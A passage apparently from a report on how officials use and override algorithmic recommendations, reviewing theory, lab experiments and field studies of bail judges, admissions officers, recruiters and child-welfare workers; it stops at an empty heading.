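The main example is a judge who jails or releases a defendant. Suppose the harm is 1 if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, and 4 if she releases someone who then commits a crime or fails to return to court. She does best to release defendants whose probability of causing trouble is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and she knows that if she releases the defendant and it goes wrong, she will face an inquiry that she dreads as much as the harm itself. A wrong release now counts as 8 for her, so she releases only defendants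 whose probability is at most 1/(1 + 8), about 11%. If she has taken the recommendation into account and still puts a defendant's risk at 15%, she jails him, although she would release him if she didn't expect an inquiry.

The pressure is often one-sided, because if the judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how he would have behaved. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test also has less to fear than one who misses a disease. Loss aversion can have the same effect without any inquiry. If the judge treats the recommended action as her starting point and weighs losses relative to it twice as heavily as gains, she uses the same 11% threshold after a recommendation to jail.

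McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty grows, people follow the advice at least as often and their decisions get no better and may get worse. A recommendation can even be worse than none, such as when the penalty is very high and the algorithm knows much less than the person. One of their examples suggests that this need not be the usual case. The judge and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail if its number is above one half. If wrongly jailing someone counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly releasing someone as a loss of 4, the judge's average loss is 0.40 without the recommendation and 0.20 with it. If she is so afraid of an inquiry that she never releases anyone against the advice, she wastes some of what she knows, but her average loss rises only to 0.225, still well below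 0.40.

The penalty can also do good if the decision-maker's own aims are at fault. Some participants at 412 Food Rescue hoped for this effect when they said the list might restrain a dispatcher with favourites. But the penalty makes the record of overrides harder to interpret. A judge who fears an inquiry releases a defendant against advice only when she is nearly certain, so her few overrides look excellent, and the record omits the good ones she was afraid to make.

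One remedy is to withhold recommendations in doubtful cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if withholding a recommendation carries no penalty, some such scheme does at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. A selective ranking that leaves close options tied might have a similar effect, since the official would have no single recommendation to go against.

### When the algorithm picks the options

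An official who sees a shortlist can reject any option on it, but she may never learn what it leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this case. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still approve every decision.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies when a shortlist helps the person who chooses from it. In one example, Alice has three possible routes, and only the best is of any value to her. She recognises it 90% of the time and mistakes the second route for it the other 10%, but never mistakes the third for it. If a map shows her only the best and third routes, she chooses correctly every time. Ranking the third route above the second is wrong by her standards, but it helps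 her more than showing her the two best routes would.

The example illustrates a theorem that a person does better if an algorithm swaps two of the options she values least, and worse if it moves her favourite down. When only the favourite has any value, the best ranking for making a shortlist puts it first and the others in reverse order of merit. An official may find it harder to choose among a panel's five strongest candidates than among five candidates when one is strong and four are weak.

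Alice scores perfectly because she always takes the best route shown, but this means the map determines the result even though she makes the choice. She would never take the third route, so showing it beside the best one has the same effect as showing the best one alone. If the map had left out the best route, she would have taken the second every time, with no sign that anything was missing. The same problem affects the override condition. When the right option is missing from the list, she cannot catch the error unless she looks beyond the list, and in those cases *h* is zero.

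Some of the benefit also depends on whether the person can recognise poor options. Song and colleagues find that a swap tends to harm people whose judgment is very unreliable, unless it involves only the options they value least, and that it also does harm when both options are close to the top. A shortlist that serves many people can also harm a minority. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the list with the highest total benefit suits the majority and can leave the minority worse off than with no list. When each person values only one option, a list of everyone's favourites makes them all better off, provided it leaves out at least one option that nobody wants. This gives some support to the seven participants at 412 Food Rescue who asked to see each group's first choice beside the top twelve, but only indirectly, because users in the model choose for themselves, while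 the dispatcher chooses for everyone.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

The override condition is based on errors measured against a known right answer. Many official decisions have no such answer, or the ranking covers only part of what the official must consider. A judge may release a father with a high risk score because he is the only carer for his children. If he then misses his court date, the data will count the override as an error. But the judge may have known he might miss it and still thought it right to release him, and she can defend that choice in public. On this view, accuracy is the wrong test, because the public needs someone who can answer for the values that the ranking leaves out.

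Counting values that the ranking leaves out can change the result of the calculation. With the ranking that was right 95% of the time, the official made about 15 overrides per hundred cases, of which 3 corrected an error and about 12 seemed to create one. If 5 of those 12 were right for reasons outside the ranking, 8 of the 15 were justified, and overriding reduced the number of wrong decisions. The missing values therefore support overriding only if they justify enough of the overrides, and someone can check this by reading the reasons case by case.

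The reply is that poor overrides harm people too. If a judge jails a defendant against advice, he loses his liberty however well she explains her decision. If the missing values justify none of those 12 overrides, about nine more people in every hundred suffer a wrong decision so that the official can use her judgment. An official can also cite unmeasured values afterwards to excuse favouritism or a bad guess, and holding the office does not make her the best judge of values. WeBuildAI's ranking at least records what 23 people involved in the work thought about need and distance.

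This reply is a strong argument against frequent overrides, but it does not show that the official should lose the power to make them. She can answer for a decision that follows the ranking if she was in a position to depart from it. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person in that position must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or refer it upwards. When the same value keeps coming up, as with defendants who are the only carers for their children, the organisation can put it into the ranking or adopt a rule for all its officials, which the people affected can then contest. Officials would still need to override the ranking in individual cases that involve facts or values nobody had foreseen, and to give reasons that someone else can check.

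If the official cannot do these things, she may have to answer for results she could not control. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should reflect real authority, so that company directors are more liable if they oversee fewer activities. By that reasoning, a dispatcher who handles a hundred donations a day should be held less responsible for each one than a dispatcher who handles five, and whoever set the caseload and chose the ranking should be held more responsible.

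## Controlled experiments on how people use computed advice

Whether an official's overrides help depends on how readily she gives up her own view and how well she tells good advice from bad. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they choose the advice and know the right answer. The advice is usually data-based, such as a statistical forecast or a risk score, but in one series of experiments it was a judgment-based aggregate, the average of many people's estimates.

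### How far advice moves a person

In the standard design, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. The researchers calculate the share of the distance to the advice that she has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 183 pounds. The advice is 163, and she changes her answer to 174. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

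When the adviser is a randomly chosen person, the participant usually does best to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* by Logg, Minson and Moore. The weight doesn't show whether the advice was worth following, since even 0.45 is too high if the advice is worthless. It also requires numerical answers. For choices, such as whether to interview an applicant, researchers count how often people follow the recommendation.

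### Aversion and appreciation

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical rules predicted better than experts, and the experts did not believe him. Researchers first tested this distrust in experiments decades later. In the best-known test, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

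Logg and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, with people giving more weight to advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Participants who read that the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who read that it was the average guess of earlier participants gave it 0.30. Starting from 183 pounds, a typical participant would have ended at 174 in the first group and 177 in the second. The same pattern appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and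 on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Whether participants had seen the algorithm fail explains much of the conflict. Those in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not, and neither had the control groups in the 2015 study, who preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of these control conditions with 403 people, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

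A third condition is whether people can change the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An official may therefore be more willing to use a ranking if she can override it, whether or not her overrides improve it.

An official who works with a ranking every day will see it fail, so she is more likely to develop an aversion to it than someone who uses it once. The failures she sees may also be a biased sample. A judge who uses a risk score never learns that a defendant she jailed would have been harmless, so she may come to distrust the score's recommendations to release people and keep trusting its recommendations to detain them.

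### The same opinion under two labels

Whichever label participants saw, the advice was the average of 415 people's estimates in the weight experiment, 275 in the song experiment and 48 in the dating experiment. The same collective opinion therefore had more influence when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm. If people react to rankings in the same way, a charity that calls its list "the algorithm's ranking" gives it more influence than one that calls it "the combined view of 23 people", although both descriptions are true.

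In a further experiment, 671 people received either one random person's estimate or an estimate that an algorithm had computed from those of 314 people. They gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that the algorithm's estimate should have received a weight of 1, because a participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314. This holds even if everyone's errors are correlated, provided that the participant is no better informed than the rest. The participants had no special knowledge, but an official who knows something the panel did not has good reason to give its estimate less weight.

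### Monitors who miss the largest errors

People can also follow a machine too closely. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people who can correct recommendations correct the right ones. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. For each student they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept each recommendation, while the other saw it already filled in as the answer and could change it.

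In the group that had to accept the recommendations, participants chose the model 66% of the time. Letting participants change the recommendations raised this share by seven percentage points but made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Participants who could make changes were still more confident in their predictions, with an average rating of 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group.

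Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving what they saw. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they did change a large error, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for other recommendations. In a choice between two options, an official who rejects bad recommendations no more often than good ones can improve on a ranking only if the ranking is wrong more than half of the time.

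This result is less surprising given what the participants knew. They had the same nine facts as the model, and its largest errors concerned students who had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, so nothing on the screen could have revealed those errors. The experiment shows that permission to correct a recommendation is of little use to people who cannot tell when it is wrong. It does not show that a dispatcher who can telephone the shelter would miss the same kind of error, because she has information of her own.

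Sele and Chugunova also report a sign of automation bias. When participants changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles further if it came from another person than if it came from the model, although the two recommendations were almost identical. In the strict sense, automation bias means following a machine when other available information shows that it is wrong. The participants had no such information, so this result is weak evidence of automation bias in that sense.

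Whether people see a machine's advice before or after making their own judgment may also affect how closely they follow it. *RisCanvi*, a tool used in Catalan prisons, predicts whether an inmate will reoffend, and staff click one of two buttons to confirm or change its assessment. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which presents two experiments modelled on this arrangement. The researchers suspect that the arrangement encourages agreement because staff never state a judgment of their own, so the computer's assessment becomes their starting point. The agreement rate alone cannot confirm this. However, participants in the standard experiment give an estimate before they see any advice, so their behaviour may understate how closely people follow a tool that gives its assessment first.

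### Better advice and less attention

Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people will study a case less when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar prediction with 181 professional recruiters. He hired each of them to review 44 job applications and decide whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters practised with feedback on the first 12 applications. The main analysis covers the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

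| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | – | about 75% | about 85% | over 99% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This supports the prediction about attention, although the two groups opened about the same number of sections in each application.

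Dell’Acqua also concludes that the weaker AI led to better decisions, but the evidence for this is thin. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also included the recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's users did better by about 0.2 points, a borderline result (*p* is about 0.05). The figures for the weaker AI are also hard to reconcile. If recruiters rejected 47% of its recommendations and were still right 75% of the time, they must have caught about 95% of its mistakes, which would be remarkable for people who were right only 72% of the time without help. An organisation should want to see the result replicated before it deliberately buys a weaker AI.

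Recruiters also made mistakes by rejecting correct recommendations. The stronger AI was right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who approved everything it recommended would have beaten the 74% that its users achieved. Its users spent no longer looking at the applications than recruiters without an AI did, yet they rejected about a quarter of its recommendations. Those with the near-perfect AI rejected 15% of its recommendations, and almost every rejection was a mistake. People can evidently be both inattentive and too confident in their own judgment.

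### A score that changes what counts

A risk score addresses one factor a judge has to consider, and it may lead her to give that factor more weight. An experiment that scores people only on accuracy can miss this effect. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested for it online with 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated decisions in two areas of government. They found that risk assessments made risk a more prominent factor in participants' decisions. According to the trade publication Government Technology, participants with the tool gave more weight to the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

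Weight on advice measures only how far people change their estimates, so it would not detect this shift in priorities. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge jailed a defendant whose risk she put at 15%, because fear of an inquiry had lowered her limit for release from 20% to 11%. A score of 15% would give her no reason to change her estimate, but seeing it might make her think harder about what could go wrong and lower her limit in the same way. The volunteers in an online simulation had no inquiry to fear, so the score seems able to shift people's priorities without one.

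Giving risk more importance also widened the gap between the treatment of Black and white defendants, because Black defendants were more likely to count as high-risk. The participants did not seem to notice that their thinking had changed. If judges react the same way, introducing a score may change a court's policy on jailing people without anyone deciding to change it. Asking the judges would not reveal the change, so the court would have to compare decisions in similar cases made with and without the score.

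For the same reason, more accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. A ranking of AI systems by the severity of their possible harms could affect an official in a similar way if her duties also include weighing the systems' benefits. Green and Chen did not test officials, and an experienced judge with a settled view of acceptable risk might be less influenced.

### The average over 106 experiments

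*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. The researchers put the resulting 370 comparisons on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results.

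On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The second comparison supports showing the advice when the law requires a person to decide, because the organisation can then choose only whether that person sees it. If the organisation could instead make the advice binding, the first comparison suggests that letting a person override it may reduce accuracy.

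Results varied widely around this average. Where the AI alone was better than the people, adding them lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). Where the people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used an AI with 73% accuracy in two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

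People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Release decisions, bail and inspections are choices from a fixed set, so the negative result is the relevant one for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work goes better because the AI can take over its routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

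Giving people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. The search for studies ended in June 2023, so these averages are weak evidence about advice from the much more capable language models that officials can consult now.

### Experience, feedback and responsibility

The experiments do not show that professionals use advice better than students or online volunteers. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public on several estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its source. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong for one of them. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with more experience gained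 more from the weaker AI and less from the near-perfect one, which is consistent with a tendency to rely on themselves. Across the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant made no significant difference.

Most participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' averages in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, people working with an AI did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different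 from zero.

The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people had no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and a possible gain when they had it (*g* = 0.30). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback does not always help, since it made participants in the 2015 aversion study abandon a better algorithm. It may do more good when people see enough cases to learn where an algorithm fails. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually followed a better AI more closely, but only when they had information that helped them judge it. Many officials lack this information. A dispatcher learns within hours that a shelter has turned a delivery away, but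 a committee that blocks the release of an AI system never finds out what the system would have done.

The participants also had little at stake. Sele and Chugunova paid up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study could earn a bonus of up to $20. None of them had to explain a decision to the person affected or defend it in court. Officials who do may follow advice more closely than the participants did because they fear blame, or examine it more carefully because they must give reasons.

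These participants also received one estimate or recommendation at a time. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could choose between a model and a person, but they never saw the two disagree about the same student. Those who guessed the man's weight saw the figure of 163 pounds but did not learn how widely the 415 guesses behind it varied. The dispatcher in Pittsburgh would have had a ranked list of twelve names with each group's average rank for each name. These experiments do not show whether a visible split between the groups would have made her pick up the telephone.

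## Field studies of officials who may override a score

Admissions officers and bail judges have more at stake than participants in an experiment, and they may know things about a case that the score leaves out. But researchers can rarely control what advice these officials receive, and often nobody learns what the right decision was. Nearly all the field evidence concerns data-based scores, and most of it comes from American courts.

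### Two scores for the same applicant

One study comes close to a controlled experiment. A selective American university had stopped requiring test scores, and its admissions officers had more applications to read. To help them, the university introduced an algorithm that predicted each applicant's chance of admission and displayed it as a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of applicants at each score. Officers could use the score to decide which applications to read early, but no score led to automatic admission or rejection.

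Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026; not the Lee who designed WeBuildAI) built two versions of this algorithm for *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. Both used the same method and the same kinds of facts, but one learned from one year of past admissions and the other from two. They were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 round. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the officers saw, and the officers did not know which version had produced it.

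If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have done better when chance gave them the higher of their two scores.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.2) |
| Second version scored them higher | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 (−0.3 to 1.5) |
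| Both groups together | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.1) |

All of these differences could be due to chance. The upper end of the combined interval is about one percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, a gain of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The study therefore rules out heavy reliance on the score but not a moderate influence.

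A larger gap between the two scores should also have had a larger effect, and it did not do so consistently. When the scores were three steps apart, the admission rates that Lee and colleagues report imply a gain of about 2.4 percentage points from the higher score. When they were five steps apart, the higher score went with a loss of about 4.3 points. (The researchers' own table reverses the sign of some of these differences, but the pattern is erratic either way.)

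Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores mattered to officers, but the algorithm had learned to predict admissions, so the rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it. The experiment cannot distinguish between officers giving the score little weight and officers using it but ignoring small differences. It also compares one score with another rather than with no score.

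### Bail judges and their benchmark

Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the study cannot show whether the officers were wise to resist the score. Bail decisions in one large mid-Atlantic city come closer to having one, because judges there may by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 of these judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020.

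The judge receives a report with two risk scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall. These overrides changed which defendants went free, but the two kinds nearly cancelled out, so judges released 83% of defendants, compared with about 84% if they had followed every recommendation.

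A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, and such an override doesn't show how well she predicts risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, her benchmark is the misconduct rate that would follow from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores.

Nobody can observe this rate directly, because judges jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, and a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. The researchers estimate it by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The estimate takes four steps:

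1. Take all defendants whose scores fall below a certain cut-off.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of these defendants she released and how many of those she released went on to miss court or be arrested.
3. Fit a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often the whole group would cause trouble if every member of it went free.
4. Repeat the calculation for other cut-offs, until the results cover all the judges' release rates.

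The third step works because some judges release almost everyone with a low score. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the outcomes in these judges' cases show what would probably have happened if stricter judges had released similar defendants instead of jailing them.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.4 points). After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The version of their paper for the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same shares. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain (interval about 41% to 97%).

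Oddly, the estimates imply that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone, lower than the 15.9% among the people judges did release. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%. Fitting the line another way lowers the estimate for releasing everyone to 13.5% and the implied rate for detained defendants to about 2%, which is hard to believe. Unpaid bail may partly explain these low rates, because the study counts people who cannot pay as detained, even if the judge thought them harmless.

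The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain than the exact share who did. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and tried best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The share was similar when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What set the better judges apart

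The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, although with so few judges the true figure could be close to zero. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

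The judges' performance seems to have depended on how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The report also describes the charges and where the defendant lives, and a court officer may add warnings, for example that the defendant threatens a witness. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for serious violence while on release, but this did not measurably reduce misconduct. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave race far more importance than the better judges did, and gave less to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances.

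These comparisons describe the better judges only roughly. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some judges in that group probably did worse than the algorithm too. The judges also had little information of their own. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, and they seldom asked the defendant anything at the hearing itself, which rarely lasted five minutes. The study is strong evidence against overrides made this way, but weaker evidence against overrides by judges who have questioned the defendant.

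### A recommendation that added no new information

The mid-Atlantic judges received predictions and recommendations together, so their reactions to the two are hard to separate. Kentucky introduced predictions first and recommendations later. Before June 2011, a court officer telephoned a judge about each arrest and could mention whether a points score put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk. A new law then kept the same score but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

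*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, after the law began recommending it for them. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Part of the increase may have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, though Albright estimates that they already did so in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation alone, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. This amounts to about five or six percentage points, since only 16% of defendants just above the line received lenient bail.

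The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant whose risk level they already knew. Albright argues that it reduced the blame for a visible mistake, because a judge whose defendant committed a crime could say that she had followed the state's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess's model has the same mechanism, though in their main example it makes a judge more likely to choose jail. Albright's data do not measure blame, and other explanations also fit. Judges may have complied because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because giving even a short reason takes more effort than giving none.

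Lee and colleagues summarise a 2019 paper in which Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Their discretion widened the racial gap in detention before trial.

### Steady totals and changed sentences

Virginia gave its sentencing judges a tool that recommended some offenders for diversion, meaning a punishment other than prison. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the diversion rate among eligible offenders could have risen by up to 25% if judges had followed every recommendation. Instead, it fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended.

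The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the tool influenced judges' decisions. As Lee and colleagues report, it led to longer sentences for offenders with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores, although the overall rate barely moved. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected, and judges used the scores less over time.

Judges were also lenient towards young offenders with high scores. This may have been a considered choice, since youth can raise predicted risk while making a person seem less to blame, and judges may weigh both when sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that Stevenson and Doleac also linked departures from the advice to longer sentences for Black offenders, which is harder to defend.

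The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court tested the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts misconduct before trial from nine facts about a defendant. Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether judges received the assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received it followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but they did not make wrongly harsh or wrongly lenient decisions at significantly different rates from judges without it.

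Judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but they might have made most of those decisions without the score. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, such as one the size of the 2.4 points in the mid-Atlantic study. If half the cases received the score and about 30% of defendants had the outcome being measured, the 95% interval for a difference would extend about four percentage points either way.

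Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the trial and found that the assessment's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, mainly because they called for cash bail too readily. Relying more on the score would probably have made decisions in that court worse, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges would mostly have done better by relying more on their score.

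Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. This is a fair summary of average effects, but the evidence from Virginia shows that an average can hide larger effects on individuals. Albright's results suggest that an explicit recommendation can influence judges' decisions even when they already have the score.

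### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, child-welfare hotline workers decide which calls to "screen in" for further action. An algorithm gives them a risk score for each family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared how workers responded to correct scores and to scores that misstated the family's risk. Lee and colleagues report that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

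The hotline finding shows that officials can tell some wrong scores from right ones, which participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had failed to do. The hotline workers had the call itself and could notice when a score did not fit it. The finding does not show that their overrides reduced errors overall, because that also depends on how often the scores were right.

In a second study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. Lee and colleagues report that the gap between the screening rates of Black and white children was 9% under the workers' decisions and would have been 20% under the algorithm's. Discretion thus narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County but widened one in Kentucky. The smaller gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions, because it does not show whether they found the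 children who were in danger.

### Reading an override rate

An organisation may start by counting overrides to find out whether its officials think for themselves. Those counts vary enormously in field studies.

| Setting | Recommendations that officials did not follow | Effect on decisions or outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons in Catalonia | about 3% | unknown |
| Bail, Public Safety Assessment trial | about 30% | no significant change in errors |
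| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 12% of those to release, 54% of those to detain | misconduct 2.4 points above the benchmark |
| Sentencing, Virginia | about 60% of those for diversion (median judge) | sentences changed, diversion rate did not |
| Bail, Kentucky | about 63% of those for leniency (median judge) | lenient decisions rose |

Kentucky has the highest override rate in the table and the clearest evidence that a recommendation changed decisions. The American Constitution Society reports the override rate, which is high because of where the state set the threshold for recommending leniency. Albright notes that the law recommended leniency in 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. Judges who did not change their behaviour would have overridden the recommendation in 58 of every 90 cases, or 64%, even if all their lenient decisions had gone to defendants it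 covered. Many overrides therefore reflected disagreement with the legislature about how lenient to be, rather than with how the score rated defendants' danger.

The state could have lowered the override rate by moving the cutoff, even if every decision had stayed the same. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched judges' earlier level of leniency. The recommendation would then have covered only the defendants judges already treated most leniently, so judges would have had less reason to override it.

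A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The Catalan prison staff who use RisCanvi may be rubber-stamping its assessments, or checking each one and finding it right. The tool may also have learned from past decisions and so match what the staff would have decided anyway. In the admissions study, the score was based on past decisions, so an officer who never looked at it would often have agreed with it.

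Comparing officials by their override rates is not much more reliable. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. A firm with such results has some reason to question the managers who override most often. But the better and worse bail judges had similar override rates, so ranking them by override rate would not show a court which were more skilled.

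More informative figures require a comparison. An organisation can test whether a score influences officials by withholding it in a random sample of cases, as Imai and colleagues did. It can test whether officials notice errors by comparing how often they override scores that proved wrong with how often they override those that proved right, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. It can then use outcomes to judge whether the overrides were worth making, but only if it can estimate what would have happened in the cases where officials prevented the outcome.

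### Why the field results differ

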